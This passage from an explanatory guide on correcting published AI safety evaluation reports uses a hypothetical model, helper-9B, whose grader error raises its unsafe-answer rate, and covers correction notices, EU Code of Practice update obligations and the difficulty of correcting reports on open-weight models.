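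Next, the developer recalculates everything that depends on the grader. The rate of unsafe answers rises to 50 out of 200, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 31%. The developer must also regrade the answers from other conditions and any rival models in the report. Suppose the report compared helper-9B with a rival that gave 40 unsafe answers, and regrading raises the rival's total to 43. helper-9B, which had looked slightly safer, now looks slightly less safe. If the developer had regraded only its own model, it would have exaggerated the difference.

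To judge whether the correction is material, the developer checks each conclusion against the new numbers. In version 1.0, the developer promised not to recommend the model for bank helplines if the unsafe rate reached 20%. The correction raises the rate above that limit, so it is clearly material. When a report sets no such limit, METR's scale for objections can help. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the main conclusion intact, and a critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion.

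Small corrections can add up. Five corrections of half a percentage point each would raise a result from 18% to 20.5%, although none looks important alone. The developer should therefore compare each new version with version 1.0 as well as with the version just before it.

Finally, the developer notifies everyone who may have relied on the old result and lists which claims still stand. The correction notice might look like this:

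| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Version 2.0, 22 July; version 1.0 of 1 July remains online |
| Model | Revision 4f2c91e, unchanged |
| Benchmark | Fraud requests 1.0, unchanged |
| Analysis | 1.0 → 1.1; the grader now reads complete answers |
| Conclusions | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| Error | The grader saw only the first 1,000 characters of each answer |
| Discovery | An outside researcher read the published answers and reported it on 15 July |
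| New results (unsafe answers out of 200) | As released: 36 → 50. With the developer's filter: 8 → 11. Refusals reduced: 194 → 196. Rival model: 40 → 43 |
| Material? | Yes; 25% is above the 20% limit for bank helplines |
| Withdrawn claims | helper-9B is safe enough for a bank's helpline; helper-9B is safer than its rival |
| Claims that stand | The model solved 9 of 50 cybersecurity tasks as released and 24 with refusals reduced, because that test doesn't use the grader |
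| Checked by | A colleague who had not worked on the first version regraded 60 answers by hand |
| Notified | External reviewers, hosts, known business users and the researcher |

The reviewers then have to decide whether their own conclusions still hold. A reviewer who examined only the plan for the cybersecurity test can confirm that nothing has changed. One who endorsed the claim about bank helplines should publish a new version of the review, even if the developer has already withdrawn the claim.

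This would be too much work for minor edits, so a one-line entry is enough for changes that affect no result or claim. For other changes, a script can recalculate most of the dependent numbers if the evaluators have kept their run records. A stronger objection is that public corrections can make honest developers look careless. Anthropic's errors are easy to find because it publishes changelogs, while a developer that quietly replaces its files may appear never to make mistakes. A long changelog is therefore poor evidence that a report is unreliable. Readers learn more from how serious the errors were, how long they lasted and whether the developer checked for similar ones.

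### Updates under the EU code

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to some of these steps. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will treat adherence to it as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that developers can also demonstrate compliance in other ways and that the European Commission will begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

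Signatories must update a model report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include serious incidents, material changes in what the model can do or how people use it, and better evaluation methods. An analysis error would count if it suggested that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The correction to helper-9B's grader might qualify if the model were powerful enough for the code to apply, but the BrowseComp correction almost certainly wouldn't.

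The deadlines depend on the reason for the update:

- If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market.
- If it learns of another reason for an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the code doesn't define in days.
- It must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.
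- Once the developer has approved an update internally, the AI Office must have access to it within five business days. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report without delay.

Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the report changed. The code doesn't require separate version numbers for the model, benchmark, analysis and conclusion. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model's release, so the AI Office should be able to investigate an old score.

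The public may see much less of the report than the AI Office, which receives it without redactions except those that national security law requires. Developers only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (the large-scale risks that the code covers). They can also remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders may therefore never see the changelog, even though those with access to the open weights may be best placed to find the next error.

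The six-month rule is also awkward to apply to open-weight models. One exception applies when the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report. People can build better tools for released weights or train them further, and the code lists additional training, new tools and greater computing power as examples of material changes. So although a developer could argue that released weights never change, the sensible reading is that the developer should consider what people can now do with them.

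### Correcting a report after the weights have spread

All the well-documented corrections above concern closed models. CAISI updated its page on an open-weight model but didn't explain the update. This doesn't establish that corrected reports on open-weight models are rare, and a developer may silently edit a model card and leave no obvious sign. There may also be less to correct. Z.ai, for example, had no scores of its own to revise for GLM-5.2 in the areas CAISI examined.

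Corrections are harder to deliver for open-weight models because the developer can't update files that people have already downloaded. Other people's pages for quantized and fine-tuned versions of helper-9B may also still include the original model card, with the 18% figure.

The developer can prepare for this by putting the report's version number and a permanent link to the latest version at the top of the model card, so that anyone who finds an old copy can check for corrections. It can also publish machine-readable corrections that list the hashes of the affected weight files. A host or company could then search for those hashes among the models it runs. The search would miss quantized and fine-tuned versions unless the people who made them had recorded which revision they started from.

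A correction can still change what people do with the model. A bank that reads the notice can stop using helper-9B on its helpline or add a filter, and a host can warn its customers. The developer can also delay its next release until it has fixed the grader and rechecked the other tests that used that grader.
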